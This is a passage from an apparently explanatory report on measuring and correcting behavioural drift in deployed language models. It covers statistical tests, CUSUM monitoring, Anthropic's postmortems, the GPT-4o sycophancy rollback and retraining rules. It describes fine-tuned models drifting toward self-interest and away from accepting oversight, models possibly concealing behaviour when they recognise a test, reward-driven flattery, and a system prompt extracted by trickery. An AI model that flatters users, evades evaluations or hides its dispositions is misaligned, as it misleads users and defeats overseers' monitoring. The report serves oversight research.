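- n = 7.84 × 0.012903 / 0.000025 ≈ 4,050

The tester needs so many responses because bad ones are so rare. In 4,050 responses, the old version would produce about 16 bad ones and the new version about 36, a gap that chance seldom produces. In 500 responses, the expected counts would be 2 and 4.5, a gap that is hard to distinguish from chance. To detect a rise half as large, from 0.4% to 0.65%, the tester would need about 13,100 responses from each version.

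The formula assumes that the responses are independent, but ten answers to the same question aren't. In Kaplan's data, the similarity between answers to reworded versions of one question multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. With a threefold increase, the number of responses needed rises from 4,050 to about 12,000. Kaplan notes that a well-known test of misaligned behaviour uses only eight questions. Asking them thousands of times measures the model's answers to those eight precisely, but reveals little about how it would answer other questions.

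The formula also assumes that the tester fixes n in advance and looks at the result once. A tester who wants to stop early needs a method such as the betting test.

### A calibrated instrument

*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) treats a behavioural test like a laboratory scale, which users check by weighing the same object twice and then weighing objects of known mass. It found no difference in output quality, down to 0.3 points on the judge's scale, between a model stored at 4-bit precision and the same model at 16-bit. So quantization may do no measurable harm, even though Model Equality Testing can often detect it.

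The version for drift starts from "stems", questions that each probe one disposition, such as whether the model would accept being shut down. A separate model rewrites every stem in six ways so that the results depend less on exact wording. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes how changing a single word can move the results. It also warns that fixed public questions can end up in a model's training data, and recommends adding fresh ones. Paraphrases can end up in training data too if they become public.

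Kaplan used 30 stems on self-interest (whether the model turns down resources and access that its task doesn't need), 30 on accepting human oversight, and 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. The harmful requests had no paraphrases. A language model classifies each reply as aligned or not aligned, and replies that hedge count as not aligned. Drift is the change in the percentage of aligned replies.

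In the null test, every version of a model answered every question twice. On self-interest, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points although nothing had changed. The 95% confidence intervals wrongly indicated a difference in 2 of 40 cases, which is what chance predicts. A reported drift of 2 or 3 points from a test of this size would therefore be weak evidence that the model had changed.

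Kaplan used the medical fine-tuning described earlier to create drift of known strength, varying the share of harmful answers in a set of 6,000 from none to all. The two models were Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The main comparison is with a model fine-tuned only on correct answers, because fine-tuning can change behaviour whatever the data. Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points after training on correct medical advice alone. Comparing with the original model would have wrongly attributed that drop to the harmful answers.

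When the classifier scored the same 600 replies again, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. In comparisons on self-interest, the classifier accounted for between 2% and 16% of the variability, and randomness in the models' replies accounted for most of the rest. Spending money on more questions therefore improves precision more than spending it on a better classifier.

The smallest drift that the instrument detects 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors (the 1.96 + 0.84 in the formula above). For self-interest, this was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, and between 6.5 and 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama. These differ because Qwen with reasoning starts out aligned about 95% of the time and Llama only about 63%. By the formula, detecting a fall from 95% to 90% takes about 430 independent replies per version, but detecting one from 63% to 58% takes about 1,500.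 Halving the smallest detectable drift requires four times as many stems.

When a comparison finds no significant drift, the instrument also reports how large a drift it could have missed. After training on 25% harmful advice, Qwen's rate of aligned answers on self-interest with reasoning off fell by 4.7 points, which was within the noise, but the true fall could have been as large as 9.2 points. Without that bound, a reader might take "no significant drift" to mean that the model had not drifted.

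A preliminary run showed that an overall score can mask a large change in one disposition. Training only on harmful advice lowered the share of aligned replies across seven dispositions by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but the self-interest score alone fell by about 18 points.

### Drift that reasoning kept out of the answers

Qwen is the model whose drift did not show when it reasoned before answering. The table gives the percentage-point change in aligned answers on self-interest, compared with the same model fine-tuned only on correct advice.

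| Harmful share of training advice | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama, which has no reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, the version trained on 75% harmful advice was within 3 points of the version trained on correct advice, but with reasoning off, the same weights were 30 points worse. Kaplan found a similar pattern on medical questions that weren't in the training set, where the 75% version gave harmful answers to 2% with reasoning on and 42% with reasoning off. The model's internal activations, measured along directions that separate replies showing a trait from replies that don't, also moved steadily as the share of harmful advice rose.

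Very little reasoning was enough to hide most of the drift. In a separate experiment, Kaplan cut the reasoning off after 256 tokens, usually before the model had finished, and the drift at 75% harmful shrank from 21 points to 5. Filling the same space with repeated dots or a stock sentence reduced the drift from 23 points to 15, though this effect is less certain.

Kaplan checked whether the model was reasoning its way to a self-serving position and then hiding it, and found misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer in fewer than 2% of replies. One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mostly changed how the model behaves when it answers directly. Another is that reasoning allows the model's original safety training to take effect again. The experiments don't show which explanation is right, and both may be.

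Either way, a test should cover every reasoning setting that customers can choose, and a report of the results should name the setting.

It is unclear how far these results apply to commercial models. Both models tested are small, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, and Kaplan caused the drift deliberately with bad medical and financial advice rather than studying a provider's real update. With reasoning on, drift appeared somewhere between 75% and 90% harmful data, but this estimate rests on a single training run at 90%. In the main experiments, Kaplan also discarded replies that ran out of tokens and asked again, which probably hid some drift. When the model had to answer after at most 4,096 tokens of reasoning, a drift of about 4 points was detectable even at 75%. The large gap between reasoning on and off is well supported for Qwen3.5-9B, but reasoning may not protect other models up to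 the same level of contamination.

### Errors by the judge and recognisable tests

Many of these measurements rely on a second model as judge, and judges make mistakes. Kaplan's answer is that a judge's biases cancel out when the same judge scores both versions. This is mostly right, but the mistakes still have a cost. If the judge flags a share s of the bad replies and wrongly flags a share f of the good ones, then

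measured difference = (s − f) × true difference

Subtracting one score from the other removes the judge's constant bias, but the measured difference is smaller than the true one. Kaplan's classifier flagged 77% of known harmful medical answers and none of the correct ones, so it would measure a true rise of 10 percentage points in harmful answers as 7.7.

False flags do more damage when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a judge catches every bad reply but also flags 1% of the good ones. The rates of 0.4% and 0.9% then look like roughly 1.4% and 1.9%, and the number of responses needed from each version rises from about 4,050 to about 10,300. A better judge added little precision in Kaplan's experiments, but it could help a lot when looking for rare failures.

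Biases don't cancel out if the judge treats the two versions differently. A new version may phrase its replies in a way that makes the judge score them wrongly, much as the formatting marks around GPT-4's code made correct programs count as failures. Similarly, Xu and Wu found that instruction-following fell by 3.9 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol under strict scoring, but by only 0.04 points under scoring that ignored surface formatting. Kaplan's classifier had trouble with replies based on a misreading of the question. Excluding them removed three marginal findings but left the main ones intact.

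The judge may drift too, since it often also runs on a commercial API. The safest course is to store every reply, as Kaplan recommends, and have the same judge score the old and new replies together. Using human judges instead doesn't necessarily help. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the two human graders agreed with each other less (a correlation of 0.41) than either agreed with the model grader (about 0.5). The main findings were the same whoever did the grading.

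The other objection is that a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test can defeat any measurement of this kind, however good the judge. Kaplan's questions did look like tests, but those that looked most like tests showed the same amount of drift as the rest. This is reassuring about accidental drift, but it can't rule out deliberate concealment. To detect that, Kaplan suggests reading the model's internal state or drawing questions unpredictably from real use.

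## Detecting drift in live traffic and the delay before an alarm

Prepared questions can reveal only the drift that they provoke. Developers can also grade a sample of the replies that users receive and check whether the share of bad ones has risen. The grader may be a person, another model, or a program that tests whether the code in a reply runs. One bad reply is weak evidence of drift, so evidence has to build up before an alarm is justified, and users keep receiving bad replies in the meantime. The detection delay is the time, or the number of replies, between the start of drift and the alarm.

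In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) argues for monitoring deployed models much as factories monitor production lines. Each interaction gets a score, and an alarm goes off when the scores depart persistently from their usual pattern. The score can measure accuracy, or it can record whether the model refused a request or the user had to correct it.

### CUSUM

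The standard method comes from factory quality control, where E. S. Page proposed it in 1954. It is called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. The developer first chooses two rates of bad responses: p₀, the normal rate, and p₁, a rate high enough to deserve an alarm. With p₀ at 0.4% and p₁ at 0.9%, the method works as follows:

1. Grade a response as good or bad.
2. Compute its log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable that grade is at the new rate than at the old one. For a bad response this is ln(0.009/0.004) = +0.811, and for a good one ln(0.991/0.996) = −0.00503.
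3. Add the result to a running sum. If the sum falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. If the sum reaches a threshold h, raise the alarm. Otherwise go on to the next response.

A bad response adds as much to the sum as 161 good ones subtract. The sum therefore keeps falling back to zero at the old rate of one bad response in 250, but climbs at the new rate of one in 111.

Without the reset, months without drift would push the sum far below zero, and later drift would have to reverse that whole decline before it could trigger the alarm. The betting test from Richter and colleagues has this weakness, but it limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. CUSUM is certain to raise one eventually, so developers instead set the average number of responses between false alarms, usually written as γ.

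### Why some delay is unavoidable

No detector can eliminate both false alarms and delay, because any sequence of good and bad responses can occur before or after drift. A developer who raises the alarm at the first bad response will detect drift quickly, but will also get a false alarm about every 250 responses. A developer who wants no false alarms at all can never raise the alarm, because even twenty bad responses in a row could occur by chance at the rate before drift.

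Between these extremes, the delay of a CUSUM detector is approximately

delay ≈ ln γ / D

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average log-likelihood ratio of a response once drift has begun. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, explains the formula in terms of evidence. Each response supplies D units on average, and keeping false alarms γ responses apart requires ln γ units before the alarm. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, showed that CUSUM is close to the best possible method. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, this was the first such result for the worst-case delay. It holds in the limit as false alarms become ever rarer.

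Suppose the rate of bad responses rises from 0.4% to 0.9% and the developer accepts one false alarm per million graded responses. Then:

- D = 0.009 × 0.811 − 0.991 × 0.00503 ≈ 0.00231
- ln 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8
- delay ≈ 13.8 / 0.00231 ≈ 6,000 graded responses

Those 6,000 responses would include about 54 bad ones, compared with 24 at the old rate.

Few developers can grade every response. If they grade one in 10,000, the service delivers about 60 million responses before the alarm, including about 300,000 more bad ones than it would have at the old rate. At 100,000 requests an hour, the alarm comes after 25 days.

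Accepting ten times as many false alarms shortens the delay relatively little, from about 6,000 graded responses to 5,000, because the formula contains only the logarithm of γ. Grading a larger share of responses brings the alarm much sooner. A developer who grades one response in 100 gets the alarm after six hours, with about 3,000 excess bad responses. But false alarms also become more frequent, because the service grades a million responses in six weeks instead of eleven years.

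The figure of 6,000 is cautious. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) notes that a threshold of ln γ is enough to keep false alarms at least γ responses apart on average, but can be much higher than necessary. In this example, a threshold of 13.8 would leave hundreds of millions of graded responses between false alarms. A threshold of about 7.2 would reduce this to a million and the average delay to roughly 2,800 graded responses, though the service would still deliver 28 million responses before the alarm. Developers can find a suitable threshold by simulation.

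### What makes real detectors slower

Both rates in the calculation, the normal rate and the raised rate p₁, are guesses. If the developer assumes a normal rate of 0.4% but it is really 0.5%, the detector with the lower threshold raises a false alarm about every 80,000 graded responses instead of every million. Measuring the normal rate to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 15,000 graded responses. A detector with p₁ set to 0.9% will usually miss a rise to 0.5%, because its sum still falls on average at any rate below about 0.62%. Running several sums side by side, each with a different p₁, reduces this problem.

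Grading errors also add to the delay. If the grader wrongly flags 1% of good responses, the formula gives a delay of about 17,000 graded responses instead of 6,000. Xie points out that interactions with a language model depend on one another, so bad responses may come in clusters. A cluster can push the sum over the threshold even if the overall rate hasn't changed.

Itkin's experiments show how far a real detector can fall short of the theory. The task was to find the point within a single reply at which a model starts to make things up. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the formula gave a minimum delay of 1.3 tokens. The best detector caught less than a third of the changes. Its delay was 11 to 13 tokens for those it caught, and 56 to 66 tokens with the missed ones included. The biggest cause of the shortfall was that the detector's score captured less than a quarter of the evidence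 in the data it received.

Some newer methods don't require the developer to know the normal distribution of scores in advance. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) adapts the betting approach to this case. Its detector learns what has changed as the data come in, and its threshold still guarantees a minimum average gap between false alarms.

ADWIN (adaptive windowing) does not require choosing p₁. It keeps a window of recent scores and tries different ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, ADWIN reports a change and drops the older scores. The window therefore grows while behaviour is stable and shrinks after a change. Once the older scores are gone, ADWIN compares new scores only with drifted ones, so a developer who ignores the first alarm may not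 get a second.

### Behaviours too rare to have been seen

If a developer looks for a behaviour in n independent trials and finds no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. This is known as the "rule of three". It holds because the probability of seeing no cases at rate p is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3.

A thousand clean conversations are still consistent with a rate of 0.3%. On a service with 100,000 requests an hour, that could mean 300 cases an hour. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 takes 300,000 clean trials. These figures also assume that the grader would have recognised a case and that the trials resemble real traffic. For example, clean conversations in English provide little evidence about how the model behaves in Portuguese.

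### Six faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's two postmortems show how long drift can last even at a company with its own logs, tests and engineers. This table gives the number of days from the start of each fault to its correction.

| Fault | Began | Corrected | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | September 4 | 30 |
| Out-of-place characters in replies | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | 8 |
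| Faulty selection of tokens | August 25 or 26, 2025 | September 4 (Haiku 3.5) and September 12 (Opus 3) | about 10 and 18 |
| Lower default for reasoning | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | 34 |
| Earlier reasoning discarded | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | 15 |
| Limit of 25 words between tool calls | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | 4 |

For the first fault, September 4 is the day Anthropic began to deploy the fix.

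That fault affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Nobody has published how many misrouted requests got bad replies, but suppose it was one in ten and the normal rate of bad replies was 0.4%. The overall rate would then have risen to 0.48% at first and to 2% in the worst hour. Even with p₁ set to the true rate and one false alarm allowed per million graded responses, CUSUM would have needed about 183,000 graded responses to detect the first rise and about 850 to detect the second. For small changes, halving the rise in the bad-reply rate roughly quadruples the delay.

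The faulty token selection was hard to diagnose for a different reason. In December 2024, Anthropic had introduced a workaround for a related problem, which inadvertently hid a deeper bug in the software that prepares the model to run on Google's chips. The deeper bug surfaced when engineers removed the workaround in August. Whether it occurred depended on which operations ran before it and even on whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

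Unlike the rest, the lower default for reasoning was deliberate. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly worse results with much shorter waits, and the company considered this a good trade. Users complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and most of them never changed the setting back. Anthropic called the decision a mistake and reversed it. Better monitoring might have shortened those 34 days, but much of the problem was that the company had misjudged what its users wanted.

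### Why the usual signals failed

In 2025, Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still finishes the task. The company also ran its tests regularly but not continuously on the systems that served customers, so they were poorly suited to catching a routing error. In 2026, several weeks of testing showed no problem with the 25-word limit. Engineers discovered the harm only after release, when they removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Drops this small are easy to miss. Detecting a fall in success rate from 80% to 77% with a fixed-sample comparison takes about 2,900 independent tasks per version, though fewer if both versions attempt the same tasks.

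Anthropic normally starts with a canary release, which gives a new version to a small group of users first. The 2025 postmortem doesn't explain why this failed, but a fault that affects fewer than 1% of requests would be hard to see in a small group. The engineers also did not immediately connect the August 29 load-balancing change with the complaints that followed.

Many Anthropic employees were using a different build of Claude Code from the public one. The bug that discarded earlier reasoning appeared only in sessions that had sat idle, and an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tried the public build. The bug had also passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software tests, and finding the cause took more than a week. Opus 4.7 later found the bug when Anthropic gave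 it the faulty code along with the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

**User reports.** Users noticed both episodes before Anthropic's tests detected them, and their reports eventually helped engineers find the causes. But the early reports were hard to distinguish from the usual complaints, and they contradicted each other because overlapping faults affected different users at different times. In 2025, once a message went to the wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there too, so some users had a consistently bad experience while others noticed nothing.

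Feedback also comes from an unrepresentative group. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, drew on three workshops and 87 papers. One workshop participant warned that people either ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when they are unhappy. Automated work produces even less feedback. A user quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three* pointed out that a drop in quality in an automated pipeline may not show until three tasks later.

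Anthropic restricts when its engineers can read conversations, particularly ones that users haven't reported. This protects users, but in 2025 it kept engineers from the examples they needed to reproduce the bugs. If an automated grader passed on only a score, a developer could run CUSUM without anyone reading the conversations, but engineers would still need examples to find the cause. Rao and colleagues describe a similar trade-off between privacy and detail in tools that summarise conversations in bulk.

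After the 2025 episode, Anthropic promised to test its production systems continuously and added checks for out-of-place characters. After the 2026 episode, it promised to have more staff use the public build and to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also promised to gradually release any change that might make the model less capable.

### Drift in one slice of traffic

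The average rate of bad responses over all traffic can barely change even when a severe fault affects a few users. Suppose a service has 50 equal groups of users, and in one of them the rate of bad responses rises from 0.4% to 5%. The overall rate rises only to 0.49%. With one false alarm per million graded responses, a CUSUM on the overall rate would take about 140,000 graded responses to detect the change. A separate CUSUM for the affected group would need about 170 graded responses from that group, or about 8,500 across all groups. Running 50 separate CUSUMs would raise no more false alarms in total than running a single one, because each receives only a fiftieth of the responses.

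Separate sums are slower to detect drift that is spread evenly across groups. If every group's rate rose from 0.4% to 0.9%, a typical group would need 6,000 graded responses of its own, or 300,000 across all groups, so it makes sense to keep the overall sum running too. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) surveys methods for watching many streams of data at once.

Choosing the groups is harder, because the developer usually has to do it before knowing where the drift will appear. Grouping by platform would have been useful in 2025, when misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, both far below the overall peak. For the 2026 bug, the useful grouping would have been by how long sessions had been idle, which few people would have thought of. Grouping by setting can also help. OpenAI's models began mentioning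 goblins often, and the mentions were concentrated in one personality setting. Small groups also receive few graded responses, so a developer may need to grade a larger share of those groups' traffic.

### Waiting for the right answer

The calculations so far assume that someone can grade each response immediately, but often the right answer is known only later. A shop may learn after 30 days whether a refund was justified, and a programmer may discover a bug weeks after accepting the code. An alarm based on accuracy needs these outcomes as labels, so the wait for them adds to the usual detection delay. If labels take 30 days to arrive and the model handles 100,000 requests an hour, a rise of half a percentage point in the rate of bad responses produces 360,000 extra bad responses before the first label from the drifted period comes in.

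Rao and colleagues list the lack of reliable reference answers as a barrier to monitoring, and cite research that found labels are often late, expensive or missing. They also found no settled way to choose baselines and alarm thresholds, or to decide how often to check.

One remedy is to combine a few human labels with many judgments from another model. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tested this on a small question-answering model whose questions became harder from step 200. The error rate passed the permitted limit at step 280. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for the method it was meant to improve on, which shortened the delay from about 250 steps to about 220.

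Developers can also watch for some changes without labels. Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text*, converted texts into vectors, sorted a baseline collection into clusters of similar texts, and measured whether new texts fell into the clusters in different proportions. More clusters made the method more sensitive, but the benefit levelled off at between six and ten. The method detects covariate drift when applied to users' prompts, but it will miss a model that gives worse answers to the same mix of questions. It could catch some of those cases if applied to the model's replies, as long as the worse answers also differ in subject or style.

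Counting an agent's actions can also reveal drift. InfoQ reports that during the 2026 episode, Stella Laurenzo analysed 234,760 tool calls from 6,852 Claude Code sessions. She found that the agent had shifted from researching before it edited to editing straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's postmortem doesn't confirm every detail of her analysis, but the symptoms fit the faults it describes.

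Signals like these are useful only if they come early enough. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) runs CUSUM, ADWIN and three other detectors on conversations with language models, and uses a sensible standard for early warning. A signal must trigger an alarm before accuracy does in the same conversation, keep false alarms at the intended rate, and do both across different models.

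## Offline intervention: prompt patches, rollback and retraining

A developer who has confirmed that a model has drifted can change it between runs in three main ways.

| Tool | What it changes | How soon it acts | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt patch | The system prompt | Within hours | A model that follows the new instruction |
| Rollback | The whole release, including the weights | About a day for GPT-4o | An earlier version that behaves well |
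| Retraining | The weights | About five hours for Cursor's Composer, often weeks or months | Trustworthy new data and labels |

OpenAI used a prompt patch and a rollback within a week of releasing its sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025. These removed the worst version, but users waited until August for a default model that was clearly less sycophantic.

### How the GPT-4o update passed its tests

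OpenAI trains each ChatGPT update partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small shift in how reward signals are weighted can be enough to make training favor flattery. Suppose a user describes a poor business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts for 25% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.675. At 30%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.69 to 0.68, and training starts to push the model toward flattery. The numbers are invented, but they fit OpenAI's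 account, in which each change had looked beneficial by itself.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees to describe how the company chose this version. Engineers built many candidates and tried the best few on a sample of users in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares the results. Users preferred replies from a candidate called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off and was too eager to validate the user.

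OpenAI's offline evaluations, which score a model on prepared questions before release, generally looked good. None of its release tests tracked sycophancy, although the company's Model Spec has a section against it, as Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025). Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI released HH despite the testers' doubts and later called this the wrong decision.

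The A/B test provided less evidence than it seemed to. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the ratings were also part of the reward. A model trained to win users' approval will tend to do well on such a test. The testers' unease was vague, but OpenAI should have given it more weight because it was the only warning that didn't depend on what users liked.

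OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over problems such as deception or personality, even when the A/B tests look good and the only evidence against the model is qualitative. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, try some updates on volunteers first, and announce even subtle changes. In July, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) noted that the company had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone outside to verify them.

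### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI's account gives days and parts of days but not clock times. Some of the details below come from The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

- Thursday, April 24: OpenAI starts the rollout.
- Friday, April 25: The rollout is complete. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announces improvements to "both intelligence and personality", and by the next day has admitted that the model "glazes too much", meaning that it flatters.
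- Saturday and Sunday, April 26–27: Staff monitor early use while complaints spread on social media. By Sunday they are sure that something is wrong, and late that night they patch the system prompt.
- Monday, April 28: OpenAI begins a full rollback.
- Tuesday, April 29: Altman says that free users went back to the earlier version overnight and that paying users will follow later in the day.

The patch therefore came between two and three days after the rollout finished, and the rollback was complete by about the fourth day. Staff spent roughly half of that time working out whether they had a problem. A sycophancy test before release could have avoided all four days, compared with at most one for a faster rollback.

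This was still quick compared with the 30 days that Anthropic's misrouting bug lasted, probably because the flattery was so blatant. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Even so, a few days is a long time for a service that 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

### Patching the prompt

Willison (2025) compared the system prompts from before and after the patch, using copies that an outsider had tricked the model into revealing. The patch replaced an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe" with instructions to be direct and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI at first blamed the original prompt and described the new wording as an antidote. OpenAI later said that the phrase about vibes was not the cause and that the patch was a temporary workaround.

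A prompt patch may help even when the people who write it have misunderstood the fault. This is useful in an emergency, but a team that sees the symptom fade may stop looking for the cause. OpenAI avoided this by starting the rollback the next day.

A prompt patch works only as far as the model follows an instruction that conflicts with its training. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive quoted by The Decoder, argued that prompting can't undo sycophancy once fine-tuning has put it into the weights. He is right that a prompt can't change the weights, but it can still change the model's behaviour. OpenAI expected its patch to remove much of the harm, though its post-mortem doesn't report how much flattery remained on the Monday.

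The instruction may also remove only the part of the behaviour it describes. A model told not to flatter could stop calling its users geniuses and still agree with their false beliefs. Georgetown Law reports a similar concern among experts, that sycophancy will become more skilful and harder to detect. Developers should therefore test whether the patched model corrects users who are wrong, since counting compliments would overstate the patch's effect.

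A prompt patch affects only requests that carry the patched prompt, and customers who use a model through an API often write their own prompts. A patch can also make other behavior worse, as Anthropic's 25-word limit did in Claude Code, and an emergency patch gets much less testing than that limit did.

### Rolling back to a flawed version

Rollback removes a whole release, so developers can use it without knowing what caused a fault, but they lose the release's improvements. When OpenAI rolled back the April update to get rid of the flattery, it also gave up that update's changes to memory, fresher data and better performance in technical subjects.

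According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI returned to a version from late March called GG, which was itself sycophantic. It was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had described as too flattering. OpenAI did not go back further partly because GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than the versions before it, and the company did not want to lose those gains.

The rollback restored GG, so ChatGPT's drift from that baseline was zero, but the model still broke the rule against sycophancy. GG had passed OpenAI's March tests, which did not measure sycophancy either. After an incident like this, a developer can run the newly written test on several earlier versions before choosing one to restore. This takes some hours, and a prompt patch can limit the damage in the meantime.

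Sadeghian and colleagues also warn that in automated systems for credit or healthcare, a rollback can silently restore a model that was replaced because of its known faults. They recommend keeping a person involved in such decisions.

A rollback also takes time. OpenAI's took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. The old version also has to be available and work with whatever has changed since, such as stored memories or new tools.

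OpenAI released the less validating model, GPT-5, in August 2025, and experts who compared it with GPT-4o agreed that it was safer. Some users complained that it was cold. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The commercial pressure that had favoured HH in April remained after the correction.

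### Three conditions for retraining

Retraining can remove a fault that every earlier version shares and teach a model things that no earlier version knew. But retraining also introduced the flattery into GPT-4o, and retraining on a drifted model's outputs can pass the drift on to its successor. Sadeghian and colleagues proposed rules, called Retrain-Alert-Rollback, for deciding when retraining is justified. They designed and tested the rules on conventional models that use tables of data to predict, for example, whether a flight will be late. The logic of the rules applies to language models better than the numbers do.

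The framework allows retraining only if three conditions hold:

1. A drift detector such as ADWIN has raised an alarm.
2. At least 70% of the examples in the training window have labels. The window starts at the estimated onset of drift, so the new model doesn't learn from outdated examples.
3. The current model's accuracy has fallen by a set amount, 5 percentage points by default, compared with its accuracy before the drift.

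The third condition needs some care because a detector takes time to react, so the examples just before an alarm have often drifted already. Using them as the "before" period would make the loss look too small, so the framework leaves a gap of 200 examples before the estimated onset. On a stream with one abrupt change, the gap cut the error in the "before" accuracy from 8.1 percentage points to 0.3. When the right answers kept changing back and forth, the error was still 31 points, which made the third condition close to useless.

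If there are signs of trouble but the conditions don't all hold, the system alerts a person and keeps the current model.

Sadeghian and colleagues score a policy, here meaning a rule for responding to drift, by its net utility:

U = correct predictions − C_r × retrainings − C_a × alerts − C_b × rollbacks

C_r is the penalty for one retraining, measured in wrong predictions. An alert carries 5% of that penalty and a rollback 20%. Suppose that over 100,000 predictions, a system that retrains at every alarm gets 85,000 right and retrains ten times. A more cautious system gets 84,600 right with four retrainings, 20 alerts and two rollbacks, for a total penalty of 5.4 C_r. After subtracting penalties, the first system scores higher if C_r is 1 (84,990 to about 84,595), and the second scores higher if C_r is 100 (84,060 to 84,000). The scores are equal when C_r is about 87.

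### The two-stage canary

Meeting the three conditions only gets a new model as far as a trial. In the first stage of this canary release, the new model handles 20% of the traffic until 300 of its predictions have labels. In the second, it handles all of the traffic for another 600 labelled predictions, while the old model keeps making predictions in the background for comparison. The system rolls back if any of the following happens:

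- the new model's accuracy falls behind the old one's by more than a set margin;
- the new model does worse than always guessing the most common answer;
- the incoming data look corrupted, for example because a sensor keeps reporting the same value.

A new model that survives both stages must still show that it is better. The test ignores cases that both models got right or both got wrong, and computes

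z = (a − b) / √(a + b)

where a counts the cases that only the new model got right and b those that only the old model got right. The new model replaces the old one if z is at least 1. With 100 such cases, 55 to 45 is just enough, since 10 divided by 10 is 1, while 54 to 46 is not. This is a low bar, which an equally good model would pass about 16% of the time.

After a rollback, the system waits before it retrains again. If the new model was simply worse, it waits for 1,500 predictions, though a severe fall in accuracy can end the wait sooner. If the data were corrupted, it waits until 200 inputs in a row have been clean or 5,000 predictions have passed.

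With these precautions, and with labels arriving 800 predictions late, one full cycle from the onset of drift to the new model's promotion takes about 6,400 predictions, including 3,700 for the canary. If the world changes again sooner than that, the framework can't keep up.

### Mixed results on thirteen streams

Sadeghian and colleagues expected their framework to beat simpler policies almost everywhere, but it did not. They tested it on eight real streams of data, including electricity prices, flight delays and insect sensors, and on five more into which they had inserted drift or corruption. When the score penalized a retraining as much as one wrong prediction, a policy that retrained on a fixed schedule or at every alarm had the highest score on every stream, although several policies tied on a stream of poker hands with no drift. The framework beat retraining at every alarm on only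 three of the 13 streams.

The framework did better when one retraining was counted as equal to many wrong predictions. On four streams, there was a range of these values in which it beat retraining on schedule, retraining at every alarm and never retraining. For forest-cover data, the range was 146 to 1,706 wrong predictions per retraining. Below that range, retraining freely worked best, and above it, never retraining did. The framework also retrained less often before the inserted drift began. On one stream it did so 60 times in 30 runs, compared with 510 for retraining at every alarm, though some of those retrainings may have been responses to real drift in the underlying data.

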